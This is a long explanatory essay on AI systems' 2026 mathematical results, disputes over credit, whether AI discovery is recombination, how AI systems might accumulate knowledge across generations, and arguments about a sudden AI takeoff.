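In mathematics, a computer can do this testing. People or AI systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language, so precisely that a computer can check every step. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled six famous questions, some largely alone and some with mathematicians.

| Question | Origin | Answer in 2026 | Check |
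|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (geometry) | 1946 | May: false | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture (algebra) | 1939 | July: false in three or more dimensions | Lean and Isabelle, another proof checker |
| Can the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow produce infinite speeds? | Prize problem of 2000 | September: yes, under a smooth outside force. November: yes, without one | Lean |
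| Is quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, well defined? | Prize problem of 2000 | October: yes | Computer check and five outside experts |
| VP ≠ VNP (theory of computation) | 1979 | November: true | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (prime numbers) | 1859 | November: true | Lean |

The Yang–Mills result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The other half, called the mass gap, was still unsolved in late November.

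These results show that AI can make discoveries, but not how much of each discovery the systems inherited, since people posed all six questions and every answer relies on mathematics that people developed.

### A counterexample from old number theory

The unit distance conjecture is about how often the same distance can occur among n points on a flat surface. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours exactly one unit away, which gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better with a finer grid. If one unit equals √65 grid steps, each point away from the edge has 16 such neighbours, which gives about 8n pairs. There are 16 because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions.

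The two sums come from factoring. We can write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours but also lengthens the distance, so the grid must be larger. The number of pairs therefore grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large enough n the count would always stay below n^1.01, n^1.001 or any other fixed power above 1.

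An internal OpenAI model changed which part of the construction grows. It kept a fixed set of primes and used larger and larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors and so give more choices. These systems have many dimensions, and keeping only one coordinate projects them onto the plane. In the systems the model used, a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so a unit step in the plane never moves a point far in the other dimensions. The resulting arrangements have at least n^(1+ε) unit pairs for some fixed ε above zero, which is enough to refute the conjecture. In a version that outside mathematicians simplified, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the extra factor, n^ε, reached 2.

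In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace where the parts of the disproof came from. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s supplies an infinite series of suitable number systems. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already built stronger versions of the series than the model needed. The argument for counting the choices resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh. Other mathematicians had used similar series to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. The new steps were letting the number systems grow without limit in a problem about the plane and proving two lemmas that make this work.

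Several of the nine outside mathematicians tried to explain why people had missed it. Will Sawin points out that the natural generalisation is to pick one larger number system and take ever bigger grids in it. Every such system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing hints that a series of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and thought of letting the systems grow, but he was put off because this approach takes a lot of time and often fails. Thomas Bloom adds that few people were trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, and fewer of them knew the relevant number theory. The model, by contrast, spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample.

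Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints amount to k yes-or-no choices and the expert needs time t after receiving them, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k combinations. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a longer one. If so, much of the model's advantage could come from trying many approaches and drawing on a wide literature. But Gowers said in May that he was relieved the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, which he thought would have needed a major new idea. By the end of November, AI had produced several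 major proofs.

### Navier–Stokes and the disputes over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a strategy that worked for a simpler equation. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the steps. Start with a flow and the outside force that drives it. Add a fine ripple that becomes strong just before the blowup time, and choose it so that the new flow needs hardly any extra force. Then add a finer ripple, and so on. As a toy version, suppose step k adds 1 to the top speed and 1/2^k to the force. The speed grows without limit, while the force never exceeds its starting value by more than 1. (A real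 proof also has to keep the force smooth.)

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used AI heavily to find a variant that also covered two harder equations. Tao wrote on 7 September that the variant had a good chance of extending to Navier–Stokes. The next morning OpenAI announced a proof of blowup with a smooth outside force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of the company's mathematicians. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that this took 88 hours, equivalent to about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent.

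Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. He also alleges that his sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, influenced the company's direction (Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*). OpenAI denies any ties to other research (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). It also denies seeing the unpublished work and says that Buckmaster's prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

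Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. The answer matters less for the question of inheritance than for the people involved, because people supplied the overall plan in either case. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy had been public since 2024, so if OpenAI's agents used it, they could have found it without Buckmaster's help.

People also supplied the plan for the proof of blowup without an outside force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster released in November, again with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the proof as following one of the expected paths. First a computer finds a flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Then a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one. The strategy was known, but nobody had managed to carry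 it out, so most of the discovery was in the execution.

The outside committee accepted the Yang–Mills proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on, according to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The unit distance proof had the same fault. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result when they made them freely available. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof, says that when a person fails to cite closely related work, colleagues assume that the person didn't know it. That assumption doesn't hold for a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all of that work. The references in an AI-written proof are therefore a poor guide to how much the system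 inherited.

### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better candidate for a new method than the Navier–Stokes proofs, which seem mainly to have carried out other people's plans. The hypothesis gives essentially the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given size. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude and announced it on 20 November.

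According to Alpöge, the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for the related problem of counting an equation's solutions in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if the degree is 1,000 and each solution counts as ten zeros, there are at most 100 solutions. The method doesn't carry over easily to ordinary whole numbers, because finding repeated zeros involves differentiation, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

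Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising setting by analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then went well beyond him. They replaced repeated zeros with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. They chained many lifts together, each playing roughly the role of one repetition. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects that step to astonish other mathematicians. He also admits to knowing little about some of the theory involved, so he probably did not supply the step himself.

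The proof still draws heavily on earlier mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large body of results and conjectures that link number theory to symmetry. The proof came out as Lean code with no readable paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein checked all of it by computer, then again with a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it has full confidence in the proof.

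VP ≠ VNP is about which formulas a computer can evaluate quickly using only addition and multiplication. For a 2×2 grid of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both combine all the products that can be made by taking one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The determinant subtracts some of these products, while the permanent adds them all. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant can be computed quickly, but the work required by the best known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the grid grows. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no quick method for the permanent exists.

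Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI released another about four hours later. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that both come with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who works on the same kind of problem, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic says an internal Claude model discovered its proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, while Anthropic researchers helped with the presentation. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. His view is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI only combines existing results.

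### Is it only recombination?

Wood gives the best argument for calling the unit distance result recombination. She believes the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier to look for one, and had worked on it for as long as they later spent on the model's solution. Nobody had a reason to bring them together. On this view, the experts already had the knowledge between them, and the model's contribution was to combine it.

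Sendhil Mullainathan saw a conceptual advance in the same result, and Arul Shankar, another of the nine, thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Both views are compatible with Wood's, since most human invention also recombines existing ideas.

Different people often discover the same thing at about the same time, which is good evidence of how much human discovery depends on shared knowledge. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (Robert Merton, 1961) reports on 264 cases that Merton studied with Elinor Barber. Two people or groups made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and more than three in the rest. A discovery seems to depend less on any particular genius if the necessary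 ideas are in circulation.

These lists do not show that every discovery was inevitable. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries are within reach, and 1,000 researchers each pick one at random. On average, about 368 discoveries get no researcher, 368 get one, 184 get two, and 80 get three or more. (The historian Derek de Solla Price made a similar calculation in the 1960s.) So we would see many simultaneous discoveries even if over a third of those within reach were missed.

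The unit distance counterexample looks like one of the unnoticed discoveries. Daniel Litt, who also checked the proof, suggests that mathematicians missed it partly because they specialise so much, and he expects AI to find others by working through whole lists of problems. If 10,000 researchers chose at random instead of 1,000, almost none of the 1,000 discoveries would go unnoticed. AI could therefore produce a burst of results just by searching more widely in what people already know. Whether the burst lasts depends on how many new discoveries each result makes possible.

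Two companies released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. 张 notes that the proofs share some ideas but differ at important points, and miho (2026), in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes them as independent. The case resembles those on Merton's list, but both models had presumably learned from much the same mathematical literature, so they were less independent than Darwin and Wallace. We also can't infer from the release times when each model found its proof, because a company may hold a result back and publish it when a rival does. The coincidence is still some evidence that the proof could be reached from existing knowledge, at least by systems that can search it this thoroughly.

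### How much a fast check matters

A refutation of the Jacobian conjecture is perhaps the easiest result of all to check. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another. For example, one map turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), which we can undo by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. The conjecture was that a polynomial formula can always undo the map if a certain measure of local stretching, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere. A map that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture. Anyone who has the map and the two inputs can check this with algebra.

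Alpöge announced such a map in three dimensions on 20 July, and Lean versions of the proof appeared the same day. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Quick verification helps a system recognise a correct answer, but the system still needs good candidates to check.

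AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improved matrix multiplication, depends on programs that can score any answer it proposes. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov and colleagues (2025) report testing it on more than 50 mathematical problems that could be scored this way. It rediscovered the best known answer in about 75% of cases and found a better one in about 20%.

Theoretical physics has no equivalent of Lean for most calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the researchers found the mistakes were in the human solutions. Since the problems were unpublished, the model could not have simply recalled the answers. But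 people had posed well-defined questions, so this is good evidence that AI can apply known methods to new cases, and weaker evidence that it can find new physics.

The evidence is thinner where results have to be checked by experiment. Google's AI co-scientist uses several AI agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test in which the system was asked how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria, a problem that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had solved but not yet published. In about two days, the system's top hypothesis matched the team's finding that the DNA takes tails from a variety of viruses. However, New Scientist reported that the researchers had given the system the team's own 2023 paper, which showed that this DNA takes virus tails, so the remaining step was much smaller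 than the headlines suggested.

The co-scientist also proposed existing drugs for a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. But many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and only clinical trials can show which ones work. These trials take years, so the difference between AI's results in mathematics and medicine may reflect how quickly ideas can be checked more than how well AI can generate them.

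The famous results also leave out the failures. Wood warns that the unit distance proof is no evidence of how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Failures matter more in a laboratory, where each wrong hypothesis can use up months of someone's work, than in a field with a proof checker, where wrong proofs mostly waste computing power.

### New concepts and questions

On the scale from recall to new concepts, the 2026 results include at least one or two new methods. New concepts or questions that came from AI are harder to find. The unit distance model did produce a useful question of its own on the way to the answer. Its reasoning included the observation that the best arrangements might need very complicated algebraic numbers. This led to the question of whether the complication could itself produce a counterexample, and to the conclusion that "Number fields deserve a closer look".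 But this was a smaller question inside one that Erdős had asked 80 years earlier.

A new concept should also help with other problems, but the evidence for this is mixed. Bloom expects number theorists to re-examine other open problems in geometry because of the unit distance proof, though he says it brings no powerful new geometric tools. Sawin tried to extend the construction to two related problems, counting distinct distances in the plane and unit distances in three dimensions, and ran into serious obstacles in both. The chains of theta lifts may turn out to be more useful, but mathematicians had been studying them for only two weeks by early December, and Strassen's asymptotic spectrum took decades to show its full value.

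Five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Mathematicians value such problems largely for the ideas they develop while working on them, and a proof that nobody understands may answer the question without providing those ideas. So far people have had to do much of the work of extracting them. Sawin found that the unit distance construction needs only one prime, where the model had used many. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 of the steps it needs without proving them, although the Lean version proves the theorem in full.

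## Can AI systems accumulate knowledge of their own?

So far, people have done most of the work of turning AI's discoveries into something others can build on. AI systems could also learn directly from one another, and their knowledge might then grow over generations, as human culture has. They would need the same four things people need, and AI has at least one mechanism for each: new variants, a way to pick the better ones, faithful transmission, and learners that can build on what they receive.

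| Requirement | In people | In AI systems | Main weakness in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New variants | Ideas, accidents, copying errors | Sampling many answers from a model | Copies of one model may search alike |
| Picking the better ones | Testing things, copying successful people | Verifiers, such as proof checkers and timed tests | Many fields lack a fast, reliable verifier |
| Faithful transmission | Teaching, imitation, writing | Copying parameters, sharing notes and code, training on an earlier model's output | Training on output can lose information |
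| Building on the inheritance | Years of schooling and practice | Reading notes and code, further training | Agents sometimes can't use what they inherit |

Copying a model's parameters is exact and quick, but it only makes more of the same model. A discovery made by one copy isn't automatically shared with the others. Accumulation depends on slower routes, in which other copies read its notes or developers train the discovery into the next model.

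### Training on unchecked output

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that model collapse can occur when models train on text from earlier models and nobody selects the good parts. As *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises the result, rare parts of the original data disappear, and the models drift towards a poor approximation of the rest.

When models train on each other's outputs, rare content disappears first because generated text tends to leave it out, according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025). Suppose each document a model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a particular fact, and the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A fact with a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in each document is practically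 certain to survive. If a fact is missing from all the documents, later models have nowhere to learn it from.

Many systems also sample in a way that favours more likely words. One setting squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With this setting, a model that has learned to produce A 60% of the time and B 40% will produce A 69% of the time. A successor trained on that output learns the 69% and, with the same setting, produces A 84% of the time. The next one reaches 96%. The successors learn nothing new with or without this setting. Without it, and with unlimited output to train on, they would keep the original 60% and 40%, because a model is already the best predictor of its own text.

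Collapse can be very slow. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated its speed for some simple statistical distributions and found that forgetting takes a long time when each generation sees many samples. For a bell curve fitted in the usual way to n samples, the variance (a measure of spread) shrinks on average by a fraction 1/n per generation. With 100 samples it halves in about 69 generations, and with a million it takes about 690,000. Forgetting is a greater risk with language, though, because many facts appear only a few times even in an enormous body of text.

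Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned whether each generation of models would throw away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), they confirmed that replacing the data each time leads towards collapse. Keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it avoided collapse across a range of model sizes and designs.

A toy calculation shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose each generation produces a batch of text of the same size, with random errors. If each batch replaces the last, it shifts the next model by a full unit, and the expected squared error after k generations is k. If the old data stay, the tenth batch is a tenth of the total and shifts the model by a tenth of a unit. The expected squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many generations follow.

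Keeping the original data therefore limits the damage, much as Tomasello's ratchet prevents slipping back, but it doesn't make later models any better than the first.

### Language models retelling texts

A model can also inherit from another model by reading its text, with no new training. Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied this with transmission chains like those psychologists use with people, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They started with 20 texts by humans, including scientific abstracts, and passed each through 50 copies of a model in turn. With six models, three instructions and five repeats, they ran 1,800 chains.

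Perez and colleagues measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then looked for attractors, meaning values that texts approach wherever they start. They fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

value after 50 retellings = I + s × starting value.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the value toward an attractor, I/(1 − s). With invented values of 800 characters for I and 0.2 for s, the attractor is 1,000 characters. A text of 3,000 characters would shrink to 1,400 after 50 retellings and to 1,080 after another 50.

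Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when models had to continue a text, weaker when they had to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they had to rephrase it without changing the meaning. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini had weaker attractors than three of the other models. More capable models may therefore distort texts less, though all six models tested are now old.

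These chains are better evidence about style than about knowledge, because nobody measured whether the texts stayed accurate. The models in a chain also couldn't reject a bad retelling and go back to an earlier one. Even if the texts had improved, the improvement would be hard to interpret, because every model was pretrained on a large part of written human culture and might have added something it learned then.

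### Generations with a score

Adding selection can change the result. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained generations of small reinforcement-learning agents on three tasks: learning a sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order on a 7×7 grid, and finding a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. It got no reward for imitation, only for doing the task well.

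The baseline was a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined, a control that many experiments on human chains lack. On the digit task, agents that had inherited from one earlier generation beat an agent trained for as long as five generations. The lineages also beat the single long-lived agent on the grid. On the route task, the long-lived agent barely learned, so the lineages are compared only with an agent with a shorter lifetime.

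Cook and colleagues think the single agents settled too early on what they learned first. A new agent starts without those habits but can still watch a competent agent. Resetting part of a single agent's network also helped, and combining resets with inheritance worked best. Some of the advantage of using generations of agents may therefore come from starting afresh rather than from what earlier agents passed on.

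A lineage of agents improves only if its members both copy well and keep exploring. In one version of the experiment, agents first learned how to learn from a demonstrator whose accuracy the researchers controlled. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents relied on copying and later accumulated less. When it was too random, they didn't learn to use demonstrations at all.

The researchers gave every agent an exact score and chose the best one in each generation, so selection was much easier than in most of science. DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the same principle on a far larger scale, using a proof checker to reject wrong proofs.

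### Reproducing known speed-ups

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, tests accumulation on a more realistic problem. Each record starts from the code of an earlier one. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31 times.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, used Claude Code to help sort the records by the source of their ideas. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas a further 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones, as contributors caught up with published research and then had to find more ideas for themselves.

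*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the early records to test how well AI agents can build on earlier human work. For each of 19 steps, an agent received the code of one record and tried to match the speed of the next. Its score was the share of the human improvement it recovered. For example, if people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, the agent scored 50%.

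Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini reached about 40% when the researchers gave it pseudocode (an outline of the program) for the improvement, and 46% when they added a description and a short paper. Single hints usually made DeepSeek-R1 worse, apparently because it tried complicated changes and introduced bugs. One record depended on a new software tool, and giving o3-mini the tool's documentation lowered its score on that step from 10% to 6%.

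Zhao and colleagues also asked o3-mini to build on its own code, with all the hints. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement but only about 20% of the second, compared with 60% of the second when it started from human code. It recovered none of the third. Each imperfect step left a worse starting point for the next, so progress shrank instead of building up.

Those models are now well over a year old. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a system built on o3, a stronger OpenAI model, started from the leading code of August 2025 and set a new best time after 90 rounds of changes and tests. Newer models can also use hints very well. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 games whose rules the player must discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 games without being told the rules and 69 when given them, so it lost most of the others because it hadn't worked out the rules.

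Later speedrun tests use different rules, so their scores are hard to compare with the 2025 benchmark. NanoGPT-Bench measures how much of five months of human progress an agent can recover. According to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 9.3%. Three months later, the AI company Prime Intellect published a test of 18 models on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The agents had no hints or internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

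| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps after a day and kept improving on its own code for more than a week, which o3-mini had failed to do. But Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method and that the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Fable 5 accumulated improvements, probably by recombining ideas it had inherited in pretraining.

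### Shared notes and home-made tools

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could build on each other's work. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Each kept a log so that a fresh copy could take over, and at one point each wrote down its best research directions for the other. Codex's best result improved from 3,296 steps before this exchange to 3,205 after it. In later sessions, which started from both agents' earlier work, Codex reached 2,950 steps and Claude Code 2,930, both fewer than a human record of 2,990.

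The agents also inherited a great deal from people during the experiment. They could read new entries by human contestants, and Prime Intellect concluded that the agents needed these entries to keep improving. In one session where only ideas that passed a novelty check were allowed, the agents failed to improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to ask what an agent was doing.

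The notes also had a drawback. Codex constantly read and updated its log, which made its work easy to resume but kept it exploring the same small area. Both agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing old ones. When Claude Code did a thorough round of removals, its record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components it had accumulated were making its results worse.

Agents can build tools as well as notes. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes software that gives a model a lasting workspace for its own programs. In this workspace, Kimi K3 wrote a function for testing ideas and used it for about 90 quick experiments and all 19 of its confirmed records. With its developer's own software, the same model edited files directly and built nothing similar. It closed 52% of the gap with the workspace and 46% without, a difference of 44 steps. Two runs of the same model typically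 differ by about 54 steps after a day, so this difference could be chance. Kimi K3 also made and used its tools within a single run, so they are not yet a library that later agents inherit.

### Byrnes on locked-in errors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that language models can build up knowledge in this way for long. Some people imagine running a million copies of a model for a week each and training its successor on their experience. Byrnes accepts that a model might improve a little by thinking about a question, writing up its answer and training on the answer alone. But some answers would be wrong. Training on them would make the model confident in those errors, which would lead to more mistakes, and the model would eventually get worse. Human mathematicians, by contrast, built their subject from scratch without proof assistants.

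Errors can spread quickly when conclusions depend on one another. Suppose 1% of a model's beliefs are false, and each new conclusion relies on ten of them. Even if the model makes no new mistakes, about 10% of its conclusions will rest on something false. If each conclusion in the next round relies on ten of those, about 63% will. But if a check after the first round catches 95% of the false conclusions and passes all the true ones, only about 0.5% of the remaining conclusions will be false, which is below the original 1%. In this example, a check has to catch roughly 90% of the errors to stop the error rate from rising.

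The main reply to Byrnes is that developers can train on an agent's finished work instead of its raw output. That work can include measurements, experimental results and criticism from people, which bring in information from outside the model. Scientists similarly leave out most of their false starts when they turn laboratory notebooks into papers and papers into textbooks.

The speedrun experiments support both sides. In July, METR (2026) ran six agents on the contest and then retested their final code. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had recorded steady progress, but their code showed no improvement when retested, because they had kept and built on changes that looked good by luck. In August, Prime Intellect saw weaker models make the opposite mistake and give up on good ideas after one failed test. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful method because of its own bugs.

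Stronger models did better. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed earlier, and checked whether old improvements still helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new one made them useless. So agents can correct their own accumulated errors, at least when a test takes minutes and the errors are in code. An error trained into a model's parameters is harder to find and remove. Byrnes's objection is most serious for subjects where nobody has a good test, and the speedrun provides little evidence about those.

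### Do copies search alike?

AI systems can pass on knowledge much better than people can. A person needs years to learn what a teacher knows, and learns it imperfectly, while a copied model has all of the original's knowledge at once. But slow, imperfect learning also leaves people knowing different things. Copies of a model start out identical, so they probably share many blind spots, even though they sample different answers and may read different notes.

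Suppose one run of a model solves a tenth of a set of problems. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 runs would together solve about 88% of the set (1 − 0.9²⁰). If every run solved the same problems, 20 runs would still solve only a tenth.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery with 80 problems, repeated some of its runs. DeepSeek and Gemini had the same outcome both times on 88% of problems, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did on 78%. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80, and if it had the same 60% chance of solving every problem, two of its runs would agree only about 52% of the time. Some of this agreement arises because some problems are harder than others, which would also make results agree across a varied group of people.

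Using models from different companies adds some variety. The nine agents in *Unsatz* solved 54 problems between them, six more than GPT-6 Astra solved alone. In *DiG-bench*, eight models beat 57 games between them, while the best one, Claude Opus 5, beat 50. These gains are modest for so many extra attempts, though most of the added models were much weaker than the leader. Prime Intellect found that almost every model in the August speedrun arrived at the same winning ideas. This could be because the models tend to produce similar ideas, or because few ideas work on this problem.

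METR asks why an agent that beats a human on a $1,000 budget can't be run twice for twice the gain. It compares optimisation to picking apples. Agents that can reach only the lower branches pick those apples cheaply, but a second agent of the same height finds few left. In the July runs, people became better value than agents once spending passed a threshold between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. The human costs are rough estimates, and the test did not include Fable 5 or Opus 5.

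OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem were therefore probably worth far fewer than 10,000 independent mathematicians, though they were enough to find a proof. Developers can try to make copies differ by giving them different instructions, notes or partners. Developers may also need to limit what the copies share. In Derex and Boyd's game, human groups did best when they were only partly connected, and Prime Intellect found that agents without internet access were slightly more creative.

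## Does the human precedent point to a sudden takeoff?

Human ancestors learned to build on one another's knowledge, and their descendants became far more powerful than any other animal. Our brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' brains but have much the same layout. Some forecasters infer from this that a fairly small change to an AI system could also bring an enormous gain in ability, perhaps before anyone had time to react.

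The human change was sudden only by the standards of evolution. Our species appeared about 300,000 years ago and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people lived only as foragers for about 96% of our species' history. To forecast AI's development from this history, we need to know what caused the change and whether AI development has anything similar.

### Small changes to brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of intelligence becoming harder to improve. By his rough dates, natural selection took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second step should have taken much longer than the first. Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to measure how much intelligence improved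 in each step.

Brain size gives him better evidence. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy, natural selection would have shrunk the brain as it became more efficient. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must still have been worth the energy.

Natural selection improved brains from the outside, with roughly constant pressure. An AI that could do AI research would improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. Yudkowsky expects such a system either to stall or to improve very rapidly, with few cases in between. Human evolution supports part of this argument, because it suggests that improvements had not run out by the time brains reached our level. But the predicted suddenness comes from feedback, which human evolution lacked because humans have never been able to redesign their own brains.

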